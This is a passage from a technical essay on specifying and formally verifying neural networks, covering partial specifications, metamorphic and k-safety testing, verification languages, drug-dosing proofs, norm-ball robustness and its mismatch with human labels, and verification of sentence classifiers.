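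For the other direction, suppose a classifier f always agrees with the oracle. Let dist(x, x′) be 0 if f gives both inputs the same label, and 1 otherwise. Two inputs with the same true label are then at distance 0, and two with different true labels are at distance 1. Since 0 is less than 1, the distance is aligned. It is a crude measure of similarity, because it treats all 3s as identical, but the definition does not require a finer one.

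"As hard as" here means that a solution to one problem gives a solution to the other with little extra work. We can classify a digit with ten distance calculations and calculate a distance by running the classifier twice. The lemma therefore means that nobody can get a perfect measure of "the same to a person" without also solving the classification task.

It does not prove that either problem is unsolvable or set a minimum for computing time or formula length. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that in general "we cannot hope to have such a distance function", which follows only if a perfect classifier is also unattainable. That may well be true of most visual tasks, but it is an additional assumption.

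The lemma also concerns only perfect alignment across all inputs, and an imperfect distance can still be useful. If each of the nine comparisons in step 3 goes wrong for at most 1% of images, the classifier errs on at most 9% of them. The lemma does not rule out a small safe region around a single input either. In the number example, every number less than 1 away from 4 is low, even though ordinary distance is misaligned. Local robustness needs only such a region, although someone still has to establish its size.

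### What a missing specification costs

Salay and Czarnecki estimated the practical impact using ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronic systems in cars. The standard calls for developers to specify a component's safety requirements completely and then check each stage of the design against the previous one. Part 6, on software, lists 83 methods for this and related work. In the standard, "verification" includes code inspection by people as well as proof.

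For each verification or testing method, Salay and Czarnecki asked whether developers could still use it without a specification. They gave a method weight 1 if the standard recommends it and 2 if it highly recommends it, then divided the combined weight of the usable methods by that of all the methods. They averaged the result over the standard's four risk levels. They also did the calculation for the opposite case, a component that has a specification but whose workings people cannot interpret.

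| Situation | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, interpretable component | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, uninterpretable component | 0.26 | 0.97 |

Without a specification, about half of the methods, by weight, no longer apply. A neural network that detects pedestrians usually has both of the problems that the table treats separately. If a method that fails under either problem also fails under both, at most 0.26 of the verification methods and 0.52 of the testing methods remain. These scores depend on Salay and Czarnecki's judgement of which methods still apply. They also count methods rather than the faults each method would catch, so losing half of the methods may not halve the protection.

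The lack of a specification also causes problems when several learned components work together. Kästner and colleagues discuss a captioning system in which one model detects objects, a second generates 500 candidate sentences, and a third selects the best. It captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The first model detected a blender that wasn't there, though with low confidence. The second generated an odd sentence, and the third selected it even though the second had ranked it 108th. Without specifications for the three models, there is no clear basis for deciding which to fix.

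Correcting one component can make the result worse. For a picture of a teddy bear, an image-captioning system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer", but there was no computer. When researchers replaced the object detector's output with a correct list of objects, the new caption included a person who wasn't there either. In conventional software with full specifications, correcting a component may expose faults elsewhere, but it should not make the system less correct.

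Salay and Czarnecki propose changing the standard so that developers write the strongest partial specification they can for each safety requirement and add explicit requirements for the training and testing data.

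## Which parts of the property can be stated exactly?

A partial specification rules out some outputs but need not identify the right one. Salay and Czarnecki define it as a constraint that all of a component's input-output pairs must satisfy. Unlike a training set, it covers inputs that nobody has collected, and people can often write it without defining the concept being judged.

### Conditions on either side of the concept

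A sufficient condition guarantees that the right answer is "yes". A necessary condition holds whenever the right answer is "yes". For a pedestrian detector f, they give these constraints:

```
Ped1(x)     ⇒  f(x) = yes      (Ped1 is sufficient)
f(x) = yes  ⇒  Ped2(x)         (Ped2 is necessary)
```

Salay and Czarnecki give a sufficient condition for being a pedestrian, Ped1, which combines the list of connected body parts from their earlier formula with a standing posture. It leaves out people in wheelchairs, but a sufficient condition doesn't have to cover every pedestrian. They also give a necessary condition, Ped2, which is "an object that is less than 8 feet tall". Dustbins satisfy Ped2 too, which is acceptable because a necessary condition only has to rule out some of the things that aren't pedestrians.

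Together, the conditions sort objects into three groups. The detector must return "yes" for a standing adult and "no" for a bus, and it may return either for a wheelchair user or a dustbin.

Neither condition is quite true, though. A mannequin satisfies Ped1. A ten-foot statue also satisfies Ped1 but fails Ped2, so no answer for the statue meets both constraints. Salay and Czarnecki say only that the conditions hold with high likelihood, but a verifier would treat them as exact. They also suggest constraints from context, for example that a pedestrian cannot be in a shop window. This excludes the mannequin, but also the person dressing it.

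A program must also be able to evaluate the conditions. Ped1 has the grounding problem because it uses terms like "leg". Ped2 is easier to evaluate because a laser scanner can measure an object's height once software has separated the object from its surroundings. Some conditions on text are simpler still. For the sentence-similarity model, "s and t are the same string" is a sufficient condition for a score of 5, and any program can check it.

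### Conditions that compare answers

Other conditions only relate the model's answers on different inputs, without specifying the right answer. An invariance requires the output to stay the same when a change g is applied to the input. An equivariance is more general and requires the change g to the input to produce a matching change g′ in the output.

```
f(g(x)) = f(x)           invariance
f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))       equivariance
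```

Salay and Czarnecki illustrate invariance with moving the content of an image one pixel to the right, which should not affect whether it shows a pedestrian. They illustrate equivariance with a program that lowers an image's resolution, where rotating the input by 90° should rotate the output by 90°. The similarity model should also satisfy an invariance, f(s, t) = f(t, s), provided people's ratings don't depend on the order of the sentences.

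Taken literally, the one-pixel condition is too strong. Suppose each move fills the empty column on the left with black. If f(g(x)) = f(x) for every image x, then moving a 1,000-pixel-wide image 1,000 times must also leave the answer unchanged, and by then the image is entirely black. The detector therefore has to give every image the answer it gives to a black one. To prevent this, the condition needs a precondition such as "any pedestrian stays in view", and the human oracle O has to judge whether that holds.

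Another repair is to require equal answers only where the network is confident, so that its answer can change on images where its confidence is low. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024) presents the first automated technique for verifying confidence-based conditions on pairs of inputs. But a network can satisfy such a condition by never being confident.

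Real networks violate even the modest version of the one-pixel condition. Salay and Czarnecki recommended convolutional networks, the standard design for images, saying that they have this invariance built in. But Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that a one-pixel shift could significantly change how leading models of the time represented about 40% of test images. Some models are built to withstand shifts in which pixels leaving one edge reappear at the other, but realistic shifts, without the wrap-around, still fooled them 11% of the time. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) traces much of the problem to pooling, a step that summarises small blocks of the image. A shift changes which pixels share a block, and accuracy recovers when the shift is a whole number of blocks.

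Software testers call conditions of this kind metamorphic relations. Each one requires that when inputs are related in one way, their outputs are related in another. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) calls such a relation a "necessary property" of the intended function, which testers can check without knowing the correct output. Testers do need to know that the inputs really are related as claimed, and two studies show how much this matters.

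Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which plays better than any human. They used properties that follow from the rules of chess. For example, rotating or mirroring the board cannot affect who should win if the position has no pawns and no castling. Leela evaluates positions from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). On 200,000 such positions, its evaluation varied between versions of the same position by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. When the difference is large, at least one of the evaluations must be wrong, but the test can't show which.

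With language, the relation between the inputs is often a judgement in its own right. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, collected 191 relations from 44 papers and ran 561,267 tests of 36 of them on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, models that are now well out of date. A typical relation is:

```
x₂ is a paraphrase of x₁  ⇒  f(x₁) = f(x₂)
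```

The models failed 18% of the tests on average. The researchers checked 937 of the failures by hand and found that only about 60% were real errors. Most of the false alarms came from limitations of the method, and rewriting the inputs with a language model didn't remove them. The output half of the relation can be stated exactly, but the input half, "is a paraphrase of", requires the same judgement that the similarity model was meant to supply.

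### Monotonicity and k-safety

People often agree about the direction of an effect when they can't agree on a threshold. A bank's staff may disagree about which incomes justify a loan, but few would defend refusing someone because they earn more. Seshia and colleagues write this as monotonicity:

```
for all x₁, x₂:   x₁ ≤ x₂  ⇒  f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂)
```

Here x₁ ≤ x₂ means that the two applicants are identical except that the second has the higher income, and the outputs are ordered from "refuse" to "grant".

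A single run of the model can't violate this condition, because the condition compares two runs. In *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models*, Christakis, Eniser and colleagues call a condition k-safety if checking it takes k runs. "A person with no income should be denied a loan" is 1-safety, and the income comparison is 2-safety. For a lunar-landing game with random elements, they compare ten attempts from one starting state with ten from an easier one, so that condition is 20-safety.

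Their specification language, NOMOS, lets users write a precondition on several inputs, ordinary Python code that runs the model, and a postcondition on all the outputs. In the notation used so far, one of their properties for COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, is:

```
{ x₂ is x₁ with 1 to 10 more felonies, and at most 20 in total }
d₁ ← f(x₁)
d₂ ← f(x₂)
{ d₁ ≤ d₂ }
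```

The outputs 0, 1 and 2 mean low, medium and high risk. Christakis and colleagues wrote 32 properties for models trained on seven datasets and found violations of 26. They ran 5,000 tests per property and repeated each run with ten random seeds. The table gives the average number of distinct violations for a few of the properties.

| Property | Neural network | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| More felonies must not lower the risk | 42.9 | 3.5 |
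| Fewer felonies must not raise the risk | 0 | 0 |
| More misdemeanours must not lower the risk | 619.7 | 0 |
| If a blurred digit is classified correctly, the sharp one must be too | 15.6 | not tested |
| More negative comments must not make a hotel review more positive | 794.6 | not tested |

The hotel property uses a recorded judgement in place of a new one. Guests wrote their likes and dislikes in separate boxes, so the test makes a review more negative by adding the dislikes from another review. No one has to judge the combined text, but the added text may not be negative, since a guest may have written "nothing to complain about" in the dislikes box.

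The first two rows show that a property can be false even when testing finds no violations. If adding felonies to a person's record lowers the predicted risk, then removing them again raises it, so the two properties are equivalent when applied to all possible people. The 42.9 violations of one are therefore also violations of the other, for which testing found none. The tests started from people in the dataset, and apparently few of them had felonies whose removal would expose the fault. The same happened with a pair of properties about violent reoffending, so two of the six properties for which testing found no violations are false.

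Christakis and colleagues point out that even a perfectly accurate model could violate one of these properties, because the property describes what people expect, and the data may not match that expectation.

### A classifier that ignores its input

A detector that returns "no" for every image satisfies every invariance, including the one for moving the pedestrian, because its answer never changes. It also satisfies monotonicity, which only requires that the output not move in the wrong direction. Strict monotonicity, which requires, for example, that a higher income give a higher score, would exclude this detector, but a yes-or-no output can't rise with every increase in the input.

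| Condition | Always "no" | Always "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Ped1(x) ⇒ f(x) = yes | fails | passes |
| f(x) = yes ⇒ Ped2(x) | passes | fails |
| f(g(x)) = f(x) | passes | passes |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ ⇒ f(x₁) ≤ f(x₂) | passes | passes |
| f(g(x)) ≠ f(x) | fails | fails |

Equivariance offers only slightly more protection. A resolution program that returns the same blank grey square for every image satisfies the rotation condition, because rotating the square leaves it unchanged.

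This happens to some extent in practice. For four of the six properties that survived testing, Christakis and colleagues found that the feature in question almost never affected the models' outputs, so the models satisfied those properties by ignoring the feature.

The last row of the table excludes constant classifiers by requiring the answer to change. Cho and colleagues' catalogue has several relations like this, such as adding a negation to a question. But a detector that is wrong about every image would pass both the last row and the invariance row whenever a perfect detector does, because swapping every "yes" and "no" doesn't change which answers are equal. Conditions that only compare answers for equality therefore can't distinguish the two detectors.

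Ped1 and Ped2 do mention the answer, and together they rule out constant detectors and the reversed detector. But a detector that returns "yes" for everything under eight feet tall still satisfies both. Narrowing the options further requires human labels or more conditions that tie particular inputs to particular answers. Invariances let one label cover several inputs. For example, a chess position without pawns or castling has up to eight equivalent orientations, so one correct evaluation applies to all of them.

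A violation of a valid condition proves that the model has made a mistake, even when nobody knows the right answer. Passing every condition shows only that the model hasn't made those particular mistakes.

### Specifying the whole vehicle

If the pedestrian is only a means to an end, the specification can describe the end, as Seshia and colleagues' emergency-braking requirement does. Written as a formula, it is:

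```
G [ vehicle moving  ⇒  dist(vehicle, object) > Δ ]
```

G means "at all times", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula refers only to positions and speeds, not to pedestrians. In a simulator, the program has access to every position, so it can check the formula exactly.

A car that never moves satisfies the formula, so a second requirement must make the car progress towards its destination. The formula can also be too strong, since a cyclist who rides up close behind the car violates it whatever the car does. A single Δ for all objects makes the car keep as far from a parked van as from a child, but a different Δ for children would bring the missing concept back into the formula.

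The concept is also needed in the proof, which covers the vehicle together with a model of its environment. To prove anything about a car that steers by camera, someone must model which images the camera would produce on a real street, including how pedestrians look in them. Seshia and colleagues note that proofs about large systems normally combine separate guarantees for each component, and that the perception network has no such guarantee.

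This approach is of little use for a caption writer or the similarity model, because what they produce is itself a judgement, and there is no further measurable outcome that a formula could describe.

### Asking for something stronger

Another way to avoid the concept of a pedestrian is to substitute a broader one that has a definition, such as "obstacle", because a system that detects every obstacle also detects every pedestrian.

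Salay and Czarnecki build this into a design they call a safety envelope. Safety depends only on a conventional program that detects obstacles, while a learned pedestrian detector runs beside it and improves the driving within the program's limits. They also describe a fallback for when the learned detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, which is to treat the object as a pedestrian if it is under eight feet tall. They consider this rule too crude to apply to every object on the road but useful for the doubtful ones, because it still rules out anything taller.

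The substitution works only when the requirement forbids misses but allows false alarms, as in "miss no pedestrian". The detector specified earlier had to return "yes" exactly when the image shows a pedestrian, and an obstacle detector violates that by also returning "yes" for lamp posts. Even when the requirement allows false alarms, they can be dangerous, because a car that brakes for every drifting plastic bag endangers the driver behind.

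Some decisions also depend on the distinction that the broader concept removes. Salay and Czarnecki's starkest example is an unavoidable collision, but they give a more ordinary one. A planner should allow for a pedestrian changing direction without warning, but assume that most other objects will keep following simple physics. It will drive too cautiously if it treats every obstacle as a pedestrian, and will fail to anticipate pedestrians' sudden turns if it treats none as one.

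### What specification languages could express by 2026

Until recently, verification tools couldn't accept most of the comparisons above. In version 1.0 of VNN-LIB, the standard input language for neural network verifiers, a specification concerns one network with one input and one output. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes such a specification as a range for each input number, a range for each output number, and a statement about which output is the lowest.

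Researchers worked around the limit by merging copies of a network. *CertiFair* (2022) joins two copies into one larger network, so that a condition on two runs of the original becomes a condition on one run of the combination. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, make such comparisons part of the language. The loan condition, for applicants described by income and debt, could be written like this:

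```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])  (declare-output P real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input B real [2])  (declare-output Q real [1]))
(assert (<= A[0] B[0]))     ; B's income is at least A's
(assert (== A[1] B[1]))     ; their debts are equal
(assert (> P[0] Q[0]))      ; yet B gets the lower score
```

The assertions describe a counterexample, so the property holds if the verifier proves that no inputs satisfy all three. Because "equal-to" marks the second network as a copy of the first, the verifier can reuse results from one for the other. In version 2.0, the language also has a precise mathematical meaning and can refer to values inside a network.

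CAISAR, Alberti and colleagues' platform, has a higher-level language that it translates for nine existing tools. An engineer can use it to state the aircraft property in feet, whereas the files that verifiers normally read contain rescaled numbers. This reduces the risk of proving something other than what the expert wrote but makes the proofs harder. One verifier, PyRAT, proved six of the ten aircraft properties in rescaled form but only two in the original units, and ran out of time on the rest. Every tool the researchers tried ran out of time on a specification that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.125.

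None of these languages has a term for "pedestrian", because their basic statements compare numbers. (A specification can also call a second trained network to recognise the concept, which raises problems of its own.)

Much can be stated exactly when the important quantities are already numbers, as in drug dosing. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to choose doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if too much accumulates in the blood. The network receives the drug's concentration c and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. They aimed to prove that the concentration never exceeds a limit C_safe, however long the treatment lasts.

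Verifiers can't handle unlimited time or the exponential curves that describe how a drug enters and leaves the blood. The researchers therefore looked for a simpler condition on a single dose. In their model, each dose raises the concentration to a peak and then wears off. The height of the peak is the dose multiplied by a number κ that depends on the patient, so it is enough to require:

```
c + κ · f(c) ≤ C_safe
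```

The condition is that the current concentration plus the new dose's peak must stay within the limit. If doses are far enough apart for each to peak before the next, the earlier doses are already wearing off when a new one arrives. A patient who starts within the limit therefore stays within it after one dose and, by the same argument, after every later dose. The condition uses only addition and multiplication by constants. The researchers used a language called Vehicle to pass it to a neural network verifier and to export it to Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In Rocq, they proved that the one-dose result extends to any number of doses. Rocq accepts the verifier's result without rechecking it, so a bug in the verifier could invalidate the whole proof.

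Dosing is easier to specify than perception because clinicians have already defined "too much" as a concentration, laboratories can measure that concentration, and equations relate it to the dose. No comparable equation relates image pixels to the presence of a pedestrian. The dosing equations must still fit the patient. The study models vancomycin as an oral drug absorbed through the gut, but hospitals treat bloodstream infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of it.

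The theorem also covers only half of good dosing. A network that always prescribed almost nothing would satisfy it and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, but they could state the missing half in the same terms, as a minimum concentration that the drug must reach within a given time. The pedestrian detector that always answers "no" has the same fault, but there is no measured quantity on which to set a minimum.

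## What is lost when a distance stands in for "the same to a person"?

A program can, however, easily measure how far one image is from another, and Albarghouthi observes that most work on verifying neural networks has concentrated on properties that use such a distance. The brightness triple, with its allowance of 0.1, was one case of local robustness. In general, the specifier takes an image c that people have labelled y, chooses a radius ε, and requires the network to return y for every image within ε of c:

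```
{ ‖x − c‖ ≤ ε }
r ← f(x)
{ class(r) = y }
```

The bars stand for distance, and the images that satisfy the precondition form a "ball" around c. The ball is a proxy for "every image that looks the same as c to a person".

### Three ways to measure a change

To measure the distance between two images, a program subtracts their corresponding pixels and combines the differences into one number. There are three common ways to do this:

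- ℓ0 is the number of pixels that differ.
- ℓ2 is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, which is ordinary straight-line distance.
- ℓ∞ is the largest difference at any single pixel.

For a 784-pixel digit, where 0 is black and 1 is white, they give:

| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| every pixel moves by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| one black pixel turns white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
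| 25 black pixels turn white | 25 | 5 | 1 |

Few people would care about either of the first two changes, but which one is larger depends on the norm. Albarghouthi points out that an ℓ∞ ball must have a radius of 1 to include a single white dot, and at that radius it also includes the all-black and all-white images. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1 includes the dot but allows large changes to only a few pixels.

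None of the three norms depends on where the changed pixels are. Twenty-five white pixels scattered over the background look like dust, but in a line they may turn a 3 into an 8. Both images are the same distance from the original under all three norms.

The choice of norm also depends on what verifiers can handle. An ℓ∞ ball is a box, because each pixel can vary within its own interval regardless of the others. A simple verifier passes these intervals through the network to get a lower and an upper bound on each label's score. If label y scores between 0.3 and 0.4 and the only other label between 0.1 and 0.2, the property holds. If y's range is 0.15 to 0.4, the ranges overlap and the verifier can't determine whether the property holds. An ℓ2 ball is round, so a verifier that uses only intervals has to enclose it in a box. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the box for a radius of 1 contains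 every possible image. More complex shapes fit the ball better but take longer to compute with.

### Wrong on both sides of the boundary

A handwritten 7 moved a few pixels to the right is still a 7. But some pixels change from black to white, so its ℓ∞ distance from the original is about 1, which puts it outside any ball of a sensible size. The triple is therefore too weak, because a network that misreads the moved digit can still satisfy it. If the ball contains an image that people would read as a 1, the triple is also too strong, because it rejects a network that reads that image as people do.

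Florian Tramèr and colleagues explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that adjusting the radius can't remove both faults. Let ε* be the distance from c to the nearest image that people would label differently. If ε is at least ε*, the ball includes that image and the triple requires the wrong label for it. If ε is smaller, the ball excludes every image beyond ε* that people would still label y. Only a distance aligned with people's labels would avoid both faults, and by Lemma 4 finding one is as hard as finding a perfect classifier. The value of ε* also varies from image to image, but researchers usually choose one ε for a whole test set.

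In one of the paper's examples, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed a photograph by an ℓ2 distance of 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole picture, was imperceptible. A network that is robust at this radius must label the pineapple a goldfinch, and one that isn't may change its label because of invisible noise. The ℓ∞ norm has the same problem. A pattern that changes each pixel by at most 16 of its 255 brightness steps can make a cat look like a shower-curtain print, but a random pattern within the same limit is meaningless to people.

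### Digits that people relabelled

By 2019, several networks gave the same answers even after quite large changes to images from MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, and many researchers considered the problem close to solved. Tramèr and colleagues tested whether people also gave the same answers after such changes.

Their program started with 100 random test digits. For each, it searched the training images of other digits for the closest match, trying small rotations, shifts and changes of size, then altered the original to resemble that match. In the ℓ∞ version, it moved each pixel towards the match by at most 0.3 or 0.4. In the ℓ0 version, it grouped the pixels that differed most and copied some of the groups, using a second network to estimate which result looked most like a real digit. The successful ℓ0 images differed from the originals in about 26 pixels on average.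 One researcher also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limits.

Forty people then labelled 100 images each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

| Alteration | Made by | Images that people relabelled |
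|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0% |
| a few pixels, by any amount (ℓ0) | program | 55% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 (ℓ∞) | program | 21% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.3 (ℓ∞) | hand | 26% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 (ℓ∞) | program | 37% |
| every pixel, by up to 0.4 (ℓ∞) | hand | 88% |

The last two rows have the same limit, so the program was worse than a person at finding a different digit within it. The 88% suggests that for most MNIST digits, the ball of radius 0.4 contains an image that people would call something else.

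The researchers then tested several networks on the relabelled images. An ordinary network matched the new human labels more often than any of the networks designed for robustness. With changes limited to 0.4, it matched the labels on 51% of the images, while a robust network called Binary-ABS matched them on 8%. The designers of Binary-ABS had reported 60% accuracy under changes of that size, but they had measured it against the original labels.

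Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks for different radii, and agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even networks trained for radii below 0.1, where changes presumably don't alter which digit a person sees in most images, agreed with people less than an ordinary network did. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training recovered some of the agreement, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than the ordinary network.

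Zhang and colleagues (2019) had proved that, for at least 87% of the test digits, one of the networks gives the test-set label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 alterations at that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made alterations, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits.

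### What the certificate proved

For each certified digit c with label y, the argument from the proof to the claim people wanted has three lines:

```
proved:      for all x in the ball,  f(x) = y
assumed:     for all x in the ball,  O(x) = y
concluded:   for all x in the ball,  f(x) = O(x)
```

The first line is a theorem about the network, and Tramèr and colleagues accept it as mathematically correct. The third line follows from the first two. But the second line is a claim about people that no verifier can check, and the relabelled digits are counterexamples to it.

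Where the assumption fails, the certificate implies that the network makes an error. If f returns y throughout the ball, and people read some image in the ball as a different digit, then f must be wrong about that image.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) uses a simple classifier to show how a network can be so insensitive. The classifier first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and every other pixel black. If the original digit is pure black and white, a change of up to 0.4 can raise a black pixel only to 0.4 and lower a white one only to 0.6, so this step undoes the change and the answer stays the same. But people can easily see a stroke with a brightness of 0.4 on a black background. The paper shows an original and an altered image that become identical after the classifier's first step, although people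 read one as a 1 and the other as a 4.

Ordinary test scores don't reveal the fault, because test sets contain regularities that don't hold outside them. In MNIST, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 is a fairly good sign that a digit is an 8, but it would presumably be a poor one for handwritten digits in general. Tramèr and colleagues construct a case that shows the effect exactly. In simplified form, each input consists of two numbers. The first is ½ or −½, and its sign is the true label. The second is 1 or −1, and in a dataset with such a regularity it nearly always has the same sign as the first. A classifier that uses only the second number is right on nearly every test input, and its answer provably stays the same under any change of up to 0.99. But changing the first number by 0.6 can reverse the true label without changing the classifier's answer.

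These results all come from small greyscale images of digits, the only images on which researchers could then train networks to withstand such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off to appear with photographs once networks for them became robust enough. They asked researchers to choose the radius more carefully.

Later researchers mostly kept the triple and changed the region. Some set its size by measuring what people notice, and others trained a network to supply the distance. For text, *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) builds the region from rewordings of a sentence and measures how well it matches the intended meaning. The paper mentions the known limitation that a ball around an image can include unrecognisable images. The objection is now familiar, but a certificate for a pixel ball still rests on the same unproved second line.

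### Swapping synonyms

The obvious small change to a sentence is to replace a word with a synonym. Albarghouthi specifies this using a thesaurus T, which returns a set of equivalents for any word. For a sentence c of n words:

```
{ 1 ≤ i ≤ n,  w ∈ T(cᵢ),  x = c with word i replaced by w }
r1 ← f(x)
r2 ← f(c)
{ class(r1) = class(r2) }
```

A network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative must then treat "This movie is delightful" and "This movie is enjoyable" alike. The compilers of the thesaurus have already judged which words are close enough in meaning, much as the aircraft engineers chose a number for "far away".

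A thesaurus records judgements about words, but the specification needs a judgement about sentences. A thesaurus may list both "inexpensive" and "shoddy" under "cheap". Replacing "The hotel was cheap" with "The hotel was inexpensive" is harmless, but "The hotel was shoddy" turns a recommendation into a complaint, and the triple still requires the model to assign both sentences the same class. The triple is therefore too strong, and it is also too weak because it doesn't cover "We paid very little for the hotel", which no single swap can produce.

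How much is lost depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues cite earlier work in which replacing "good" with "best" changed whether one sentence followed from another. For example, "The café serves good coffee" follows from "The café serves good coffee and dry cake", but "The café serves the best coffee" does not. The difference doesn't matter for a network that only separates praise from complaints.

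A stronger version of the specification lets every word change at once. With five options per word, a 20-word sentence has 5²⁰ variants, or about 95 trillion. Verifiers use word embeddings to avoid running each variant separately. For each word, they take the interval from the smallest to the largest value among its synonyms in each embedding coordinate, then prove the property for all combinations of values in those intervals.

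These intervals contain more than the synonyms. Suppose a single number represents each word, with "inexpensive" at 0.2, "cheap" at 0.3 and "affordable" at 0.6. The interval from 0.2 to 0.6 also includes any unrelated word at 0.5, along with countless numbers that represent no word. Albarghouthi notes that similar words tend to have similar embeddings, which keeps the intervals narrow in practice. With arbitrary embeddings, the intervals could be arbitrarily wide.

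### The embedding gap

Casadio and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings of sentences. The competition benchmark with boxes around reworded sentences has the same gap. Every point in a ball around an image is itself an image that someone could look at. But there is no way to turn every point in such a box back into a sentence, so people can't inspect the box by reading its contents.

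A proof about such a region is correct but useless if the region contains no real sentence except the one at its centre. Another problem arises if the region contains sentences with a different meaning. Casadio and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" They asked Vicuna, a language model, to rephrase this, and one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If both sentences fall in a region where the classifier provably answers "this is a question about being a robot", it is guaranteed to misclassify the second.

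### From a sentence to a proved box

Their application is a small classifier that screens messages before they reach a chatbot. One version has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, since some laws require an honest answer. Its dataset has 6,800 queries. The other has to recognise medical questions, so that the chatbot can avoid giving medical advice, and uses 2,917 queries. Each version goes through five steps:

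1. Reword the sentences that the classifier must catch. Simple rules introduce typing errors ("Are you a robt?") or change words ("Can u tell me if you were a chatbot?"), and a language model rephrases whole sentences.
2. Embed each sentence and its rewordings, using an existing language model (in 30 dimensions in the main experiments).
3. Draw a region around each sentence and its rewordings. The tightest convex shape would be ideal, but for 7 points in 30 dimensions the work grows like 7¹⁵, or nearly 5 trillion. Casadio and colleagues use a box instead and rotate the axes first, because points along a diagonal fit much more tightly in a tilted box than in an upright one.
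4. Train the classifier by repeatedly searching each box for the point where it does worst and correcting its answer there.
5. Ask a verifier to prove that the classifier gives the right class to every point in the box.

The proof covers only the small classifier and leaves out the embedding model, partly because of size. The best verifiers can handle tens of millions of parameters, and BERT, a small language model by current standards, has about 110 million. If the rewording or the embedding goes wrong, the specification will be wrong too, and the verifier cannot detect this.

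Rewording sometimes changes a sentence's meaning. Two annotators compared 290 rewordings with their originals. Among Vicuna's rephrasings of the robot questions, one annotator judged that 20% no longer fit their original label and the other put it at 24%, though they often disagreed about which ones. Other rephrasings kept the topic but lost the sense of the question. For example, "Hair loss!" became "Baldness is upon thee!"

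Even a deliberate change of meaning can be acceptable, depending on the task. Casadio and colleagues allowed negation in questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, because "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. They ruled it out for medical questions, where it would have turned "pain when straightening knee" into "no pain when straightening knee".

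### Small regions hold few sentences

The usual measure of success is the share of regions that a verifier can prove. Casadio and colleagues also measure generalisability, the share of newly generated rewordings whose embeddings fall inside the regions. The table gives both measures for a classifier without the special training of step 4. The verifier, ERAN, is fast but sometimes fails to prove true properties. The cubes extend a fixed distance from each sentence in every direction, regardless of meaning.

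| Regions | Robot: proved | Robot: covered | Medical: proved | Medical: covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cubes, radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| cubes, radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| one large box, trimmed to exclude other classes | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |
| boxes around word changes | 1.80% | 47.67% | – | – |
| boxes around rephrasings | – | – | 50.09% | 28.74% |

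The smallest cubes do very well in the "proved" columns, but for the medical questions, all 989 of them together contain only 10 of the 11,209 new rewordings. Making the cubes ten times wider raises the coverage, but most of the proofs then fail.

On the medical questions, boxes built from rewordings cover about as much as the larger cubes, and ERAN proves ten times as many boxes as cubes. Part of this advantage comes from ERAN's imprecision. Marabou, a more exact verifier, proves 61.57% of the boxes and 37.96% of the cubes.

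The coverage figures in this table count every region, including those the verifier could not prove. Coverage for the robot questions was 47.67%, but ERAN proved fewer than one in fifty of those boxes. The new rewordings also came from the same kinds of generator that had produced the boxes, so real users' questions might fall outside the boxes more often.

A later experiment in the same paper counts only rewordings inside proved boxes. It uses Vicuna's rephrasings as well as the typing errors and word changes. The last row for each task adds a filter that discards rewordings whose embeddings differ too much in direction from the original's.

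| Classifier | Boxes proved | New rewordings inside proved boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot, ordinary training | 2.56% | 2.85% |
| Robot, trained on the boxes | 15.92% | 19.00% |
| Robot, trained on the boxes, with filter | 21.89% | 21.65% |
| Medical, ordinary training | 58.71% | 58.82% |
| Medical, trained on the boxes | 70.61% | 70.05% |
| Medical, trained on the boxes, with filter | 73.47% | 70.60% |

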